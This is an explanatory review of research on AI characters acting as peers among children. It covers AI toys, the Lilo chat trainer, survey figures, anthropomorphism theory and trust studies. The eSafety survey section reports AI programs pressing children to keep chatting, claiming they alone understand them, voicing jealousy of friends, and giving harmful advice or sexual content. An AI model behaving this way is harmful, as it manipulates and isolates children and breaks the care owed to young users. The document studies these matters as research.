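# AI Characters as Peers in Children's Social Groups, and What Disclosure and Design Should Require

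## Peers, AI characters and where children meet them

An AI character is a program with a name and a persona that converses with a child through an app, game, toy, robot or chat. Developers often present it as a friend, teammate or classmate, roles that other children normally fill. Research on the effects of this is new. Most experiments have tested one child with one machine, although children also meet these characters when they are with friends and classmates.

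In October 2025, eight children aged 6 to 11 played in small groups with talking plush toys from the company Curio at a University of Washington design workshop. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the children tried to find out who the toys were. Nina (all the names are pseudonyms) asked one toy its name, and when it answered "Grem" she lifted it closer and told it hers. When a toy said its favourite number was seven, the three children in the group squealed, and Ivy hugged the toy. Logan said they now knew three things about it, and Ivy told him it was four, because they also knew that it didn't know Taylor Swift. Ivy also asked a toy for its phone number and was disappointed that it had none. Questions like these are a mild form of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to something that is not human. Some children placed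 the toys in "pre-K", the American class for four-year-olds, which made the toys younger than any of the children.

### What a peer is

Developmental psychologists use "peer" for someone of roughly equal age and standing, whom a child must negotiate with rather than obey or command. Willard Hartup, who studied children's friendships, called children's ties to each other horizontal and their ties to parents and teachers vertical, because adults know more and hold more power. Jean Piaget drew a similar distinction in 1932 after watching Swiss children play marbles. Younger children treated the rules as fixed by their elders, while older ones understood that the players could change a rule if everyone agreed.

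The difference between peers and adults matters because adults make allowances. A parent guesses what a seven-year-old meant, lets her win, and usually makes the first move after a quarrel. Another seven-year-old does much less of this, so the two have to settle for themselves whose turn it is, what counts as cheating and how to start talking again. Dangol and colleagues' review of research on play describes children practising cooperation and perspective-taking as they negotiate rules, roles and stories with peers. In rougher play, children also test rules or reverse who is in charge, partly to find out where the limits are.

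Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, emphasize what children learn from friction. A child who runs into disagreement and misunderstanding has to consider another person's needs, and learns that people can repair a relationship. They take this from Dana Suskind's *Human Raised*, and it is more an argument about human relationships in general than a measured effect of peers. For adolescents, the skills to learn also include forming and ending relationships, understanding the norms of different groups, and managing conflict, according to Anne Maheux, a psychologist quoted in a tip sheet from Children and Screens, a nonprofit institute on digital media and child development.

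Peers can also hurt each other. In *Lilo*, Elbaum, Malik and colleagues (2026) asked 26 Hebrew-speaking children aged 9 to 11 about the past six months in their class WhatsApp groups. Nine had received insulting replies, six had kept quiet for fear of them, and five had lost their place in a group against their will. Most reported none of these things. But others in such a group can take away a child's standing, and a misjudged message stays where everyone can see it.

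### How an AI character works

The same researchers, at the University of Haifa, built Lilo, a practice chat in which the parts of an AI character are easy to see. A child joins a WhatsApp-like conversation between two AI characters, Sagi and Reut, who are already quarrelling. Sagi refuses to invite Reut, his good friend, to his birthday party because it is for boys only. A third character, also named Lilo, comments as a mentor.

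All three run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, one word or piece of a word at a time. The same model can write lines for a pirate, a tutor or a ten-year-old. Elbaum and colleagues used a commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without training it further.

The model's output sounds like Sagi because of the persona, a written instruction that the model receives along with the conversation. Sagi's persona gives his name, age and gender, his part in the story, his traits, his way of writing (short messages, slang, the odd emoji), his teaching purpose, and rules for varying his behaviour, with sample replies. Children can write such instructions themselves. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 76 children aged 7 to 9 in five elementary schools bring in a toy and answer questions such as "What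 is your toy's job or special purpose?" Their software, ToyTalk, turned the answers into a persona and let the children talk to the result. The model fills in traits that a persona leaves out, and it may drift away from the specified ones.

Software outside the model stores earlier messages and sends some of them back to the model with each new request, so the software's designers decide what the character "remembers". In Lilo, the record lasts for one session, and each character receives a different selection of its messages. Sagi and Reut never receive the mentor's comments, which helps them appear to be two children who are unaware of any lesson. Makers of AI toys, by contrast, advertise memory that carries over from one conversation to the next.

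Finally, the character needs a rule for when to speak. A chatbot talking with one child can simply reply when the child has finished, but a group needs a more complex rule. In Lilo, a separate component called the orchestrator reads each message from the child, picks which characters will answer and in what order, and sets how stubborn they will be. If the child writes nothing for 60 seconds, the characters start talking to each other, partly to draw the child back in. These settings shape the conversation a great deal. Over 26 sessions, the children wrote 261 of the 936 messages (28%), fewer than the 270 from Sagi alone.

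### Where children meet them

Companion apps are the clearest case. On Character.AI, a user picks or invents a character and chats with it. Companies market such apps mainly for friendship, emotional support or romance. General assistants such as ChatGPT are marketed for help with tasks, but children also use them socially. "ChatGPT is my friend," one respondent aged 9 to 17 told Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that surveys families about technology.

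In games, the character may be on the child's team. In 2025, Epic Games added a Darth Vader character to Fortnite that players could recruit to their squad and have conversations with. Five of the eight children in the Washington workshop listed "video game AI" among the kinds of AI they used, though that label could easily include older computer opponents that follow a script.

Hello Barbie, a talking doll of the 2010s, chose its replies from some 8,000 recorded lines. Newer toys, including Curio's Grem, Gabbo and Grok (unrelated to the chatbot Grok), FoloToy's plush animals and Haivivi's BubblePal, generate their replies with a language model. The three Curio toys have the same conversational abilities but different personas. The company presents Grok as a fearless rocket and Grem as a warm-hearted, wise companion.

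Classroom AI is mostly a tutor so far. Among Americans aged 9 to 17, 38% have used an AI learning tool such as Khanmigo, according to Common Sense Media. An agent that joins a project group as a member is still largely a research proposal. *Exploring Teachers' Perspectives on Using Conversational AI Agents for Group Collaboration* (2026) examines what teachers think of such agents before any students work with them. Group chats already have AI participants, such as Meta AI, which answers in a WhatsApp group when a member tags it.

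Several children are likely to interact with an AI character together when it is in a toy, game, classroom or group chat, but the large surveys measure chatbot use instead.

### How many children use them

Some of the most detailed figures on social use come from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. In *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 between 2 February and 4 March 2026. They reached the children through their parents, using a commercial online panel, and used quotas and weights to match the sample to the population on age, gender, location and several other traits. Children ticked the tools they had used, and the researchers sorted these into assistants and companions according to how companies market them.

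By this count, 78% of the children had ever used an assistant and 8% a companion. In the four weeks before the survey, 65% had used an assistant and 4% a companion. ChatGPT was the most used assistant (70%) and Character.AI the most used companion (5%). A fifth of the 1,539 children who had used either kind did so daily.

Of these users, 54% had used the tools for something personal or social. A third had asked what to do in a situation, 22% had chatted about feelings or challenges, 17% had "hung out" with the program or talked about their interests, and 12% had role-played. Hanging out was more common among users aged 10 to 12 (21%) than among teenagers (15%).

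The companion label is a poor guide to where children use AI socially. Among companion users, 43% had used the app socially (a rough figure, based on 77 children), against 28% of assistant users. But assistants have so many more users that, on these figures, about 22 in every 100 Australian children had used an assistant socially and only about 3 in 100 a companion app. Parents mostly know about their children's use of assistants, but only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion were aware of it.

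One user in five reported at least one interaction that Herbert and colleagues class as potentially inappropriate or harmful. The largest group, 13%, reported controlling behaviour: the program tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop (8%), suggested that it alone understood them (5%), or suggested that they would not be okay without it (4%). The program had told 3% that it was jealous of time they spent with friends or family. Nine percent had encountered hateful remarks about groups of people, 6% had received harmful advice, and 6% had been bullied or treated hatefully themselves. Among users aged 13 to 17, 7% had received nude or sexual images or taken part in sexual chat. The survey did not establish whether the teenagers had asked for this.

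These figures are children's own reports from a volunteer panel, and children who answer a survey that came through a parent may hide what they do with a companion app. The harm questions covered assistants and companions together, so the answers can't show which kind is worse. The fieldwork ended days before 9 March 2026, when Australian rules on age-restricted material began to apply to AI services. The published figures do not separate children who chatted alone from children who chatted with friends.

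Common Sense Media ran a comparable American survey in the same month. Its sampling method was better because the parents came from a randomly recruited panel. Even so, after refusals at every stage, the survey represented only about 4% of the people originally approached.

| | Australia, February–March 2026 | United States, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children surveyed | 1,950, aged 10–17 | 1,204, aged 9–17 |
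| Ever used an AI assistant (Australia) or chatbot (US) | 78% | 67% |
| Youngest group | 64% (aged 10–12) | 58% (aged 9–12) |
| Oldest group (aged 16–17) | 89% | 77% |
| Talked with AI about feelings or problems | 22% of users | 37% of users |
| Met harmful or inappropriate material | 20% of users | 17% of chatbot users |

The two surveys agree fairly well on use. The gap on feelings may be partly due to wording, since the American children rated how often they did each thing, from constantly to never, while the Australian children said whether they had ever done it. The American survey also asked children whom they would go to first with feelings or personal problems, and 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who often feel lonely, 14% chose a chatbot.

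Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), a second American survey, covered 1,211 children. It found that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Only 15% of users aged 9 to 12 said they enjoyed it "a lot".

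Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* reports that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion, far more than the 10% the Australian survey found at the same ages. The American figure comes from a survey of 1,060 teenagers that NORC at the University of Chicago conducted in spring 2025, according to eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025). Jacqueline Nesi, who studies teenagers and technology, suspects that some of them counted any chatbot as a companion. That seems likely to explain much of the gap, because the Australian researchers decided themselves what counted as a companion.

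### How far an AI character can be a peer

No AI character is a peer by the psychologists' definition, partly because it has no age. Sagi's stated age is just a line in his instructions, and the children put the Curio toys in pre-K. The toys also knew more than a pre-K child would, and Logan found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12".

An AI character has no social standing to lose, and children risk little of their own when they talk to it. If a child insults Sagi, the software blocks the message before it reaches Sagi and shows it to the child on a red background. The children told Elbaum and colleagues that they felt safe experimenting because nobody would hold their words against them. This is good for practice, but it also removes the social risk that makes a real class chat hard.

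An AI also has no needs. It can praise, remember and disagree, Shah and Murphy-Reuter write, but it never needs comfort and its feelings cannot be hurt. In the tip sheet from Children and Screens, Maheux worries that young people who get used to such a partner will expect friends who never disagree, and the psychiatrist Andrew Clark adds that they get no chance to be supportive themselves. The closest thing to a need in these accounts is an AI toy running out of power, which gave the children nothing to negotiate. Two children aged 5 and 6 had named the toy Gremmy, tied a bow round its ear and put it in a doll's bed. When its power ran out, it told them to find a charger, and the 5-year-old began searching the house.

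Developers can write some conflict into AI characters. Sagi resists compromise, while Reut acts hurt when the child dismisses her and presses a passive child to take a position. These exchanges require patience and seeing the other side. But the resistance eases predictably. The characters start at the highest of four difficulty levels, and the orchestrator moves them down one level after two or three constructive messages in a row. A real child may stay angry after three well-phrased messages, or forgive after a clumsy one.

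The children often spoke to the Curio toys politely, saying "please" or asking permission to ask a question, but some gave orders when a toy did not do what they wanted. The toys shut down only at the words "go to sleep", so "go to bed" didn't work for a boy named Elias, who later complained that the toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Two children who wanted different things would have had to bargain, but the toy had no reason of its own to stay awake, so there was nothing to bargain over. Children don't seem to ask for a bargaining partner when given the choice, either. Most of those who designed a character for Xiao and colleagues gave it a friendly personality and a supportive role, which is closer to a helper than to an equal who wants the same turn.

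Still, membership of a group depends partly on whom or what the group accepts. *Exploring Teachers' Perspectives on Using Conversational AI Agents for Group Collaboration* cites earlier research in which how fluently and actively an agent took part affected whether people accepted it as a legitimate collaborator. Doubts about its reliability or role made them less willing to do so. None of this requires the agent to have needs. A character that proposes a rule or takes a side can change what three children do next, and in that limited sense it can act as a peer.

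There is only limited evidence on whether children learn from it what they learn from each other. After one session with Lilo, which lasted about 18 minutes on average, the children felt more able to cope with unpleasant messages, whether aimed at themselves or at someone else, but did not find such messages significantly easier to recognise. The children knew that Sagi and Reut were AI, and there was no comparison group. The researchers measured confidence on the same day and did not follow the children back into their class chats.

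## How children sort AI characters into persons, machines or something else

The children who practised with Lilo knew Sagi and Reut were AI but still argued with them about the birthday party. A child can know a character is a machine and still think it has feelings, or that someone was unfair to it. Most research on this used robots, and psychologists disagree about whether the children were forming a new category of being or playing along with a character.

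### Why a character seems human

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three causes to explain when people anthropomorphize and when they don't. The first is elicited agent knowledge. People know far more about humans than about any other kind of agent, and they fall back on this knowledge when something behaves a little like a human. The second is effectance motivation, the wish to understand, predict and control what happens around them. Waytz, in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, takes this term from work published in 1959. The third is sociality motivation, the wish for company.

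Curio's plush toy Grem has a name and a voice, and it answers questions about itself. The only conversation partners a young child knows well are people, so the child treats Grem like a person, as Nina did when she introduced herself.

Effectance motivation, the desire to understand and deal effectively with one's surroundings, matters when the toy does something puzzling. When Elias's toy did not shut down at "go to bed", he concluded that it didn't listen to him. That explanation gives a child something to try next, such as repeating the command more firmly, though here that would not have helped.

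Sociality motivation predicts that a lonely child will see Grem as more of a person than a child with friends in the room will. If so, studies of one child alone with a machine may overstate how human it would seem to three children playing together. None of the studies below measured this in both settings.

The theory treats humanlikeness as a matter of degree. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) find this incomplete. They cite a study in which people rated a robot low on experience (hunger, pain, fear) and moderate on agency (memory, self-control), and they point out that people can't work out from such a rating how to deal with the robot in front of them. The rating does suggest that humanlikeness has several dimensions.

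### Alive, thinking, feeling

Researchers therefore ask children about one property at a time. In *How do young children deal with hybrids of living and non-living things*, for example, Saylor, Somanader and colleagues (2011) asked 3- and 4-year-olds which properties typical of living things or machines applied to humanoid robots, a girl and a camera.

Children often describe robots as partly like living things and partly like objects. *Behaving as or behaving as if?* (Severson and Carlson, 2010), a review of earlier studies, reports that children as young as 4 rarely call a robot alive or give it biological properties, yet say that it can perceive, think and have emotions. Among 7- to 15-year-olds who played with a robot dog, 21% said it was alive, 74% that it could have feelings, 83% that it could be their friend, and 90% that it would not be all right to destroy it. The last figure is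 hard to interpret, because a child might say the same about an expensive computer.

These answers don't all change in the same direction with age. In one of the studies that Severson and Carlson review, 5-year-olds believed that people have brains and robots don't, while 7- and 11-year-olds thought a robot had a brain, though one unlike a human's. Experience may matter as much as age. Children who knew more about robots were less likely to call them alive but more likely to call them intelligent in their own way.

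*Extraordinary entities* (Weisman, 2022) concludes from a wider set of studies that only very young children are confused about whether robots are living creatures. People of all ages readily treat robots as able to plan, remember and reason. They disagree much more about whether a robot can have complex emotions or relationships, and children say yes more often than adults. Weisman's conclusions seem broadly right, but the age at which confusion about life ends is less clear than she suggests. In one study, half of the preschoolers attributed biological properties to a robot dog, and the 21% figure above comes from school-age children.

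### The Robovie study

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) give the most detailed answers to all of these questions in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now*. They introduced 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, to Robovie, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. Each child spent 15 minutes with it. Robovie shook hands, talked about the corals in an aquarium, asked for help with a ball in its way, complimented the child's shoes but got their colour wrong, and played a guessing game. When it asked for a hug, 94% of the children gave it one.

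Robovie was about to guess in the next round when a second experimenter came in and told it to go into the closet. Robovie said this was unfair. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said that this hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the closet: "It's dark in there, and I'll be all by myself." The experimenter led it in by the arm, and the child then took part in a 50-minute interview.

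| What the child said | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% | 79% |
| It has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| It can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| I could trust it with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% | 57% |
| Stopping its turn was unfair, as it said | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| Putting it in the closet was not all right | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
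| It should get paid for teaching all day | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
| It should be allowed to vote | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |
| A person cannot own it | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| A person cannot sell it | 17% | 12% | 3% | 11% |

Many more children thought that Robovie had feelings than thought it was alive. When asked whether it was a living being, 14% of the children said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not choose. One child in this last group called it "half living, half not".

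How many children thought Robovie could be wronged depends on how strict the test is. For comparison, 98% said it would not be all right to put a person in the closet, and every child said it was fine to put a broom there. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter standard. A child had to say that the act was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where people do it all the time, and that the reason was fairness or harm to Robovie. By this standard, 31% of the children thought someone had wronged the robot, against 74% for a person in the same position.

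Only 11% of participants said that a person could not sell Robovie, but 63% said it was not all right for aliens to sell robots like Robovie to other aliens on an Earth without humans. Kahn and colleagues designed the alien story to remove human interests from the question, but they also changed the wording. Participants may have understood "Can a person sell Robovie?" as a question about what is possible or legal, whereas "is it all right?" is a question about morality.

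The 9- and 12-year-olds gave similar answers overall, and the 15-year-olds were more sceptical. Kahn and colleagues warn against concluding that children simply grow out of seeing Robovie as a mental, social and partly moral being, because more than half of the 15-year-olds still saw it that way. The table supports this for friendship and the interrupted turn, but not for feelings or the closet. The study included no adults, so it can't show whether the decline continues or whether 15-year-olds are unusually sceptical.

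A person controlled Robovie over a wireless network, because no robot of the time could have managed the whole session alone. When the interviewer mentioned another child who had suspected this, 81% of the children said that child was wrong. Every child also heard the robot's complaints about the closet just before answering questions about its feelings. The study had no comparison group in which the robot went into the closet without complaining, so there is no way to tell how many of the 60% were agreeing with what Robovie had said about itself.

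### A new category?

Kahn and colleagues take the 38% who would not choose between living and not living as a hint that robots may become a new kind of being for the people who grow up with them, though they call this idea highly speculative. They compare the choice to being asked whether an orange object is red or yellow, when a person might say neither and both. Philosophers and psychologists call the most basic kinds, such as animals and artifacts, ontological categories. *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011) extends the idea from robots to other embodied systems with a persona. That would cover Grem, but not a character that exists only as text in a group chat.

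Severson and Carlson list five kinds of evidence that the hypothesis needs:

- Children's answers cut across the existing categories.
- The answers are real beliefs and not pretence.
- Children see robots as like people in what they do, though not in what they are made of.
- These views do not disappear as children grow up.
- Children who grow up with better robots hold them more strongly than earlier generations did.

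The Robovie results are good evidence for the first and partial evidence for the fourth. The older finding about robot brains weakly supports the third. The last rests only on a prediction, since nobody had compared generations when Severson and Carlson wrote.

Weisman doubts that the first item on the list is strong evidence. Like robots, germs, spirits and plants straddle the line between animate and inanimate, and that line is still unclear even though people have lived with plants throughout human history. Young children are known to have trouble classifying plants. A child who calls Robovie half living may therefore be struggling with an old boundary rather than adding a third category beside animals and artifacts.

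She thinks it is more useful to ask which causes a child expects to affect the robot. Gravity, illness, goals and relationships all affect people. Children expect goals, and often relationships, to affect a robot, but only the youngest expect illness or growth to. This question fits what children do with toys like Grem better than asking whether the toy is alive, because a child in the middle of a game needs to know what the toy will do next.

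### Belief or pretence

Clark and Fischer give a different account of the same behaviour. A visitor to Florence can point at one object and say that it is marble from Carrara, a statue by Michelangelo, and David getting ready to kill Goliath. All three statements are true, and the visitor is not confused. Clark and Fischer argue that people likewise treat a social robot as a machine, as a depiction, and as the character it depicts, with whom they pretend to interact. On this view, social robots belong in the same category as hand puppets and ventriloquists' dummies.

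This would explain many of the children's answers in the Robovie interview. The interviewer used the name "Robovie" for both the machine and the character, and that ambiguity is a real weakness in the questions. A child can consistently think that the character has feelings and that a shop could sell the machine. Clark and Fischer say that 89% of the children thought a person could sell Robovie, but that figure is slightly too high because Kahn and colleagues counted undecided and missing answers together with the yeses.

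Kahn and colleagues had already replied to an earlier version of the argument. They said that the children kept to their views through a long interview in which the interviewer sometimes challenged them, and that what the children said matched how they had behaved. They also cited a doctoral study in which Severson asked 7- and 10-year-olds directly whether they had to pretend, for instance, that a robot dinosaur called Pleo could feel a touch. The children admitted to pretending about a stuffed dog but not about Pleo.

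The first two points are fairly weak. Children can keep up a game for an hour, and a child who has just hugged a robot has some reason to stay consistent. Behaviour is also a poor guide to belief. Severson and Carlson describe experiments in which adults gave a computer kinder feedback when the same computer asked for it, although they said treating computers as human was inappropriate. Children who said "please" to the Curio toys may likewise have been polite out of habit, without believing or pretending anything.

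Severson's question to the children is better evidence, because the results with the stuffed dog show that they could recognise their own pretence. But Rueben (2023) cautions that people may have little insight into whether they are treating a robot as a depiction, so their reports about it may be incomplete or wrong.

Severson and Carlson also argue against pretence on the grounds that a child who pretends is usually in charge, as when she decides that her teddy bear is hungry. A robot's persona, by contrast, comes from its maker, and the child has to discover it. This argument does not cover every AI character. The children who used ToyTalk had considerable control over their toys' personas, as does anyone who invents a character on Character.AI. By the same reasoning, pretence should be more common in those cases.

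The children's ages also suggest that they didn't treat Robovie as an imaginary companion. About a third of 9-year-olds report having such a companion, but only 9% of 12-year-olds do. If the children had treated Robovie as one, the 12-year-olds should have been much more doubtful about its feelings than the 9-year-olds, but they weren't. This doesn't rule out other forms of pretence, such as absorption in a film, which continues into adolescence and adulthood.

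Several kinds of evidence could separate the two readings better:

- Interviewers could ask about the machine and the character in different words. If children give feelings only to the character, that favours Clark and Fischer.
- Children could sort robots, people and dolls into real, pretend or both, as Severson and Carlson propose.
- Researchers could check whether children who pretend a lot also attribute more to robots. Clark and Fischer cite a 2018 study in which they did, which is a point for their side.
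- A child who is pretending should be able to drop the game when something depends on it, such as whether to rescue a broken toy or a living pet.

Some papers propose positions in between. *The second-order problem of other minds* (2023), a reply to Clark and Fischer, suggests that people may see robots as genuine agents with fewer capacities and fewer moral rights than humans. That would fit a child who objects to the closet but not to the sale. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2023), in *Children's interactions with virtual assistants*, argue that experience with assistants such as Alexa may lead people to see robots as real agents of a unique kind.

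The evidence so far does not establish that children place AI characters in a new category. But make-believe does not explain why some children said they had to pretend with the stuffed dog and not with Pleo. A child who is pretending already knows that the character is a machine, so she learns nothing new from a reminder that it is an AI, but that reminder may not be enough for a child who believes the character has feelings.

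### What changes with language models

Robovie needed a hidden human to hold a conversation, but chatbots built on language models can do it without help. In *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, Jayathilake and Ma (2026) reviewed 35 studies of children under 18 using these chatbots. They looked for "drivers", features that led children to treat a chatbot as human, and matched them to the three-factor theory.

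| Driver | Studies | Example | Link to the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like persona | 19 | Noel, a 12-year-old with low vision | Elicited agent knowledge |
| Supportive companionship | 16 | A chatbot that introduces itself as "your AI friend" | Sociality motivation |
| Adaptive scaffolding (help that adjusts to the child) | 14 | Questions that get harder as the child improves | Effectance motivation |
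| Non-human embodiment | 10 | A talking emu, tree or lagoon | An addition to the theory |

Jayathilake and Ma conclude (last row) that coherent conversation is enough to make a character seem human, whatever it looks like. If so, giving a chatbot a robot face would do little to stop children from treating it as a person. The conclusion is plausible, but the studies don't isolate the effect of conversation. Some of the non-human characters had cartoon faces, or bodies that moved in time with their speech, and the review doesn't compare them with a version that only talked.

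The review also sorts what children did into five outcomes, one of which was building social ties with the chatbot as a friend, teacher or teammate (20 studies). In 12 studies, children explained the chatbot's failures in human terms, saying, for example, that a silent chatbot was tired, scared or dead, much as effectance motivation predicts. Another 12 reported mixed moral behaviour, which ranged from thanking the chatbot to deliberately abusing it. In 10, children tested how far they could go with the chatbot by telling it secrets or checking whether it remembered them.

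The fifth outcome, which appeared in eight studies, is what Jayathilake and Ma call dual consciousness. A child correctly says that people programmed the chatbot, then asks it its favourite colour or whether it is happy. Jayathilake and Ma describe this both as holding two contradictory understandings at once and as a willing suspension of disbelief, which are different things. If Clark and Fischer are right, there is no contradiction, because the first remark is about the program and the second is addressed to the character. The review therefore shows that the combination is common with language models too, but does not establish what it consists of.

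Jayathilake and Ma's claims about age call for caution. They grouped the studies by Jean Piaget's stages of development and found romantic attachment and deliberate abuse only from about age 12, but both findings rest on the same single study. They also write that dual consciousness is largely absent in the youngest group, roughly ages 2 to 7, though their own table places two of its four forms there. They did not find children of that age recognising a chatbot's disclaimers about being an AI. Few of the studies included children under 6, many did not report exact ages, and most lasted one or a few sessions.

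### A chatbot, a parent and 23 children aged 5 and 6

In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) studied 23 children at the lower end of this range. Their character was Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4. Each child told stories in three sessions of up to ten minutes, one with Fluffo, one with a parent and one with both. Only two had used an AI chatbot before. A researcher read each of Fluffo's lines before the child heard it.

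Afterwards the children answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do. Each score below is an average out of five.

| Can it, or can your parent ... | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| See, hear and so on | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Feel happy, sad and so on | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Pretend, joke and so on | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Understand, learn and so on | 4.44 | 4.85 |

The parents scored higher in every row, and the gap was widest for feelings. A fifth group of questions, about wants and intentions, had too many missing answers to use.

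Some of the answers behind the high scores for perceiving and knowing may simply be correct, although Kim and colleagues read them as strong anthropomorphism. Fluffo did pick up the children's speech, and a light showed when it was listening, so a 5-year-old who says it can hear is fairly accurate. The scores for feelings are better evidence that the children saw something human in Fluffo, but Kim and colleagues did not ask about a plain toy for comparison.

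Children who saw more of a mind in Fluffo did not talk with it more or prefer it more often. When asked for their favourite session, 8 of 19 children chose the one with Fluffo alone, 7 chose the one with Fluffo and the parent, and 4 chose the one with the parent alone. Yet they exchanged more than four times as many turns per minute with a parent as with Fluffo. The check on every reply probably slowed Fluffo down, so the difference in turn rate is weak evidence of how engaged the children were.

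During the sessions the children wore a cap that shines near-infrared light through the skull and measures oxygen-rich blood in the tissue just below, where a higher level suggests more brain activity. Kim and colleagues were interested in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the upper forehead that is active when people think about what someone else knows or intends. They had usable data from 16 to 18 children, depending on the brain area.

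On the right side of this area, children who believed Fluffo could see and hear more had higher activity when they were alone with it (a correlation of 0.68) and lower activity when a parent was there too (−0.66). There was no link when children were with only the parent. Kim and colleagues suggest that a child who thinks Fluffo perceives her works harder to guess what it is thinking, and that a parent takes over some of this work by explaining and clearing up misunderstandings.

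This shows a link between what the children said about Fluffo and how their brains responded to it. The link held when the researchers corrected for testing several brain areas, and also when they accounted for age and sex. But the session with both partners always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new, so familiarity could have lowered activity, as could the parent's presence. The researchers also measured each session against the average of all three, so a child with high activity in one session will tend to have lower values in the others. The two opposite correlations are therefore probably not independent.

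Children with more activity when alone with Fluffo also reported being more scared, with a correlation of 0.59. This result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests. The children rated their mood only once, after the last session, and their average fear rating was 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4. Very few can have been frightened, and in a group this small a handful of children could produce the whole correlation.

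The measurements also cannot show whether a child believed that Fluffo had a mind. Severson and Carlson describe a theory that children use the same mental process to understand real people and to play a pretend character. If that is right, the area could be just as active in a child who is only pretending that Fluffo listens.

### Children who meet AI characters from infancy

All of the children in these studies could already talk, and most had learned to talk around people and ordinary toys. That is changing. In an essay for an institute at the Technical University of Munich, Gökçe Şahin writes that AI toys in particular have lowered the age at which children first interact with artificial agents. Young children already tend to attribute life and thoughts to inert objects, a tendency Piaget called animism. Nobody knows how it develops when the objects can answer them.

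The finding about experience with robots suggests that early contact will make children more accurate about what is alive, and that they will credit machines with an intelligence of their own. Festerling and Siraj expect a deeper change, in which children's idea of what is human shifts as they grow up with things that combine human and non-human qualities in new ways. If they are right, "does it have feelings?" might mean something different to a child born in 2025 than it did to the children who met Robovie.

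Babies can't answer such questions, so researchers have to watch where they look and whom they follow. Şahin points to a 2010 experiment on whether infants follow a robot's gaze, but it can't show what the same infants will think of a talking toy at 5. Severson and Carlson recommend following children from several birth years over time, which would separate the effects of growing older from the effects of growing up with better machines. The 35 studies of language models include very few children under 6 and only a handful with repeated contact. Until someone follows children who had a toy like Grem as babies, we won't know whether 15-year-olds in 2012 were sceptical because of their age or because they grew up without such toys.

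## How children decide whether to believe an AI character

A child can think that Grem has feelings and still doubt its answer to 12 times 12. Psychologists use the term selective trust for a child's choice of which source to ask and believe. They measure it with a standard experiment designed for human speakers, and several teams have since replaced one speaker with a robot. Most of these robots followed a script and taught the names of objects to one child at a time. Such names are a small part of what an AI character might tell a child in a game or a group chat.

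### The selective trust experiment

Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, ran the experiment with 42 five-year-olds. Each child watched videos of two unfamiliar women naming familiar things. One woman named a car and a dog correctly, while the other called the car a "ball" and the dog an "apple".

Two unfamiliar objects then appeared on the screen, one beneath each woman. Each woman pointed to her object and called it the "Toma". The researcher checked that the child remembered who had pointed at what, and then asked the child which object was the Toma. In many versions, the child is also asked which speaker they would like to ask, before either one names the new object.

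The objects gave no clue to the answer, so a child who guessed had an even chance of siding with the accurate woman. Of the 39 children who picked one object, 30 (77%) chose the accurate woman's, compared with the 19 or 20 expected from guessing. If all 39 had guessed, 30 or more would have chosen hers only about once in 1,900 tries, so guessing is a poor explanation. But nine children sided with the woman who had just called a dog an apple, so not every 5-year-old shared the group's preference.

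Children might choose this way simply because they pay more attention to a speaker whose words match what they see. To test this, Schütte and colleagues also reversed the order, so that the women named a new object before the children learned who was accurate. Of the 37 children who picked one object, 29 still chose the one named by the woman who turned out to be accurate, and 16 of those 29 mentioned her accuracy when asked why. Many 5-year-olds can evidently judge how good a speaker is at naming things and use that judgement to reconsider what she said earlier.

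### When the speaker is a robot

In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant* (2024), Li and Yow tested 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore. Each child met one speaker, either an adult or Nao, a small humanoid robot. The speaker named familiar objects, correctly for some children and wrongly for others, and then named new ones. The researchers recorded whether the child accepted the new names. According to *Robots vs. humans* (2023), an account from the researchers' university, the adult matched her movements to the robot's, and someone else asked the questions so that the child would not feel pressured to agree with the speaker.

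Children of all ages in the study trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate adult. When the speaker had been wrong, children under about 4 years 7 months accepted more from the adult than from the robot, while older children treated the two alike. Li attributes this to children relying more on a speaker's record, and less on who the speaker is, as they get older. No child had to choose between a wrong adult and a wrong robot, so the younger children's preference is a difference between separate groups, with only about 15 children in each if the researchers spread them evenly.

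A larger Chinese study supports the finding for younger children. In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) assigned 180 preschoolers (average age 4 years 1 month) to a robot, voice assistant or human that was either accurate or inaccurate. Whether the children believed a machine depended on how accurate it had been, but they generally trusted the humans even after errors. Children this age therefore seem to judge machines more strictly than people.

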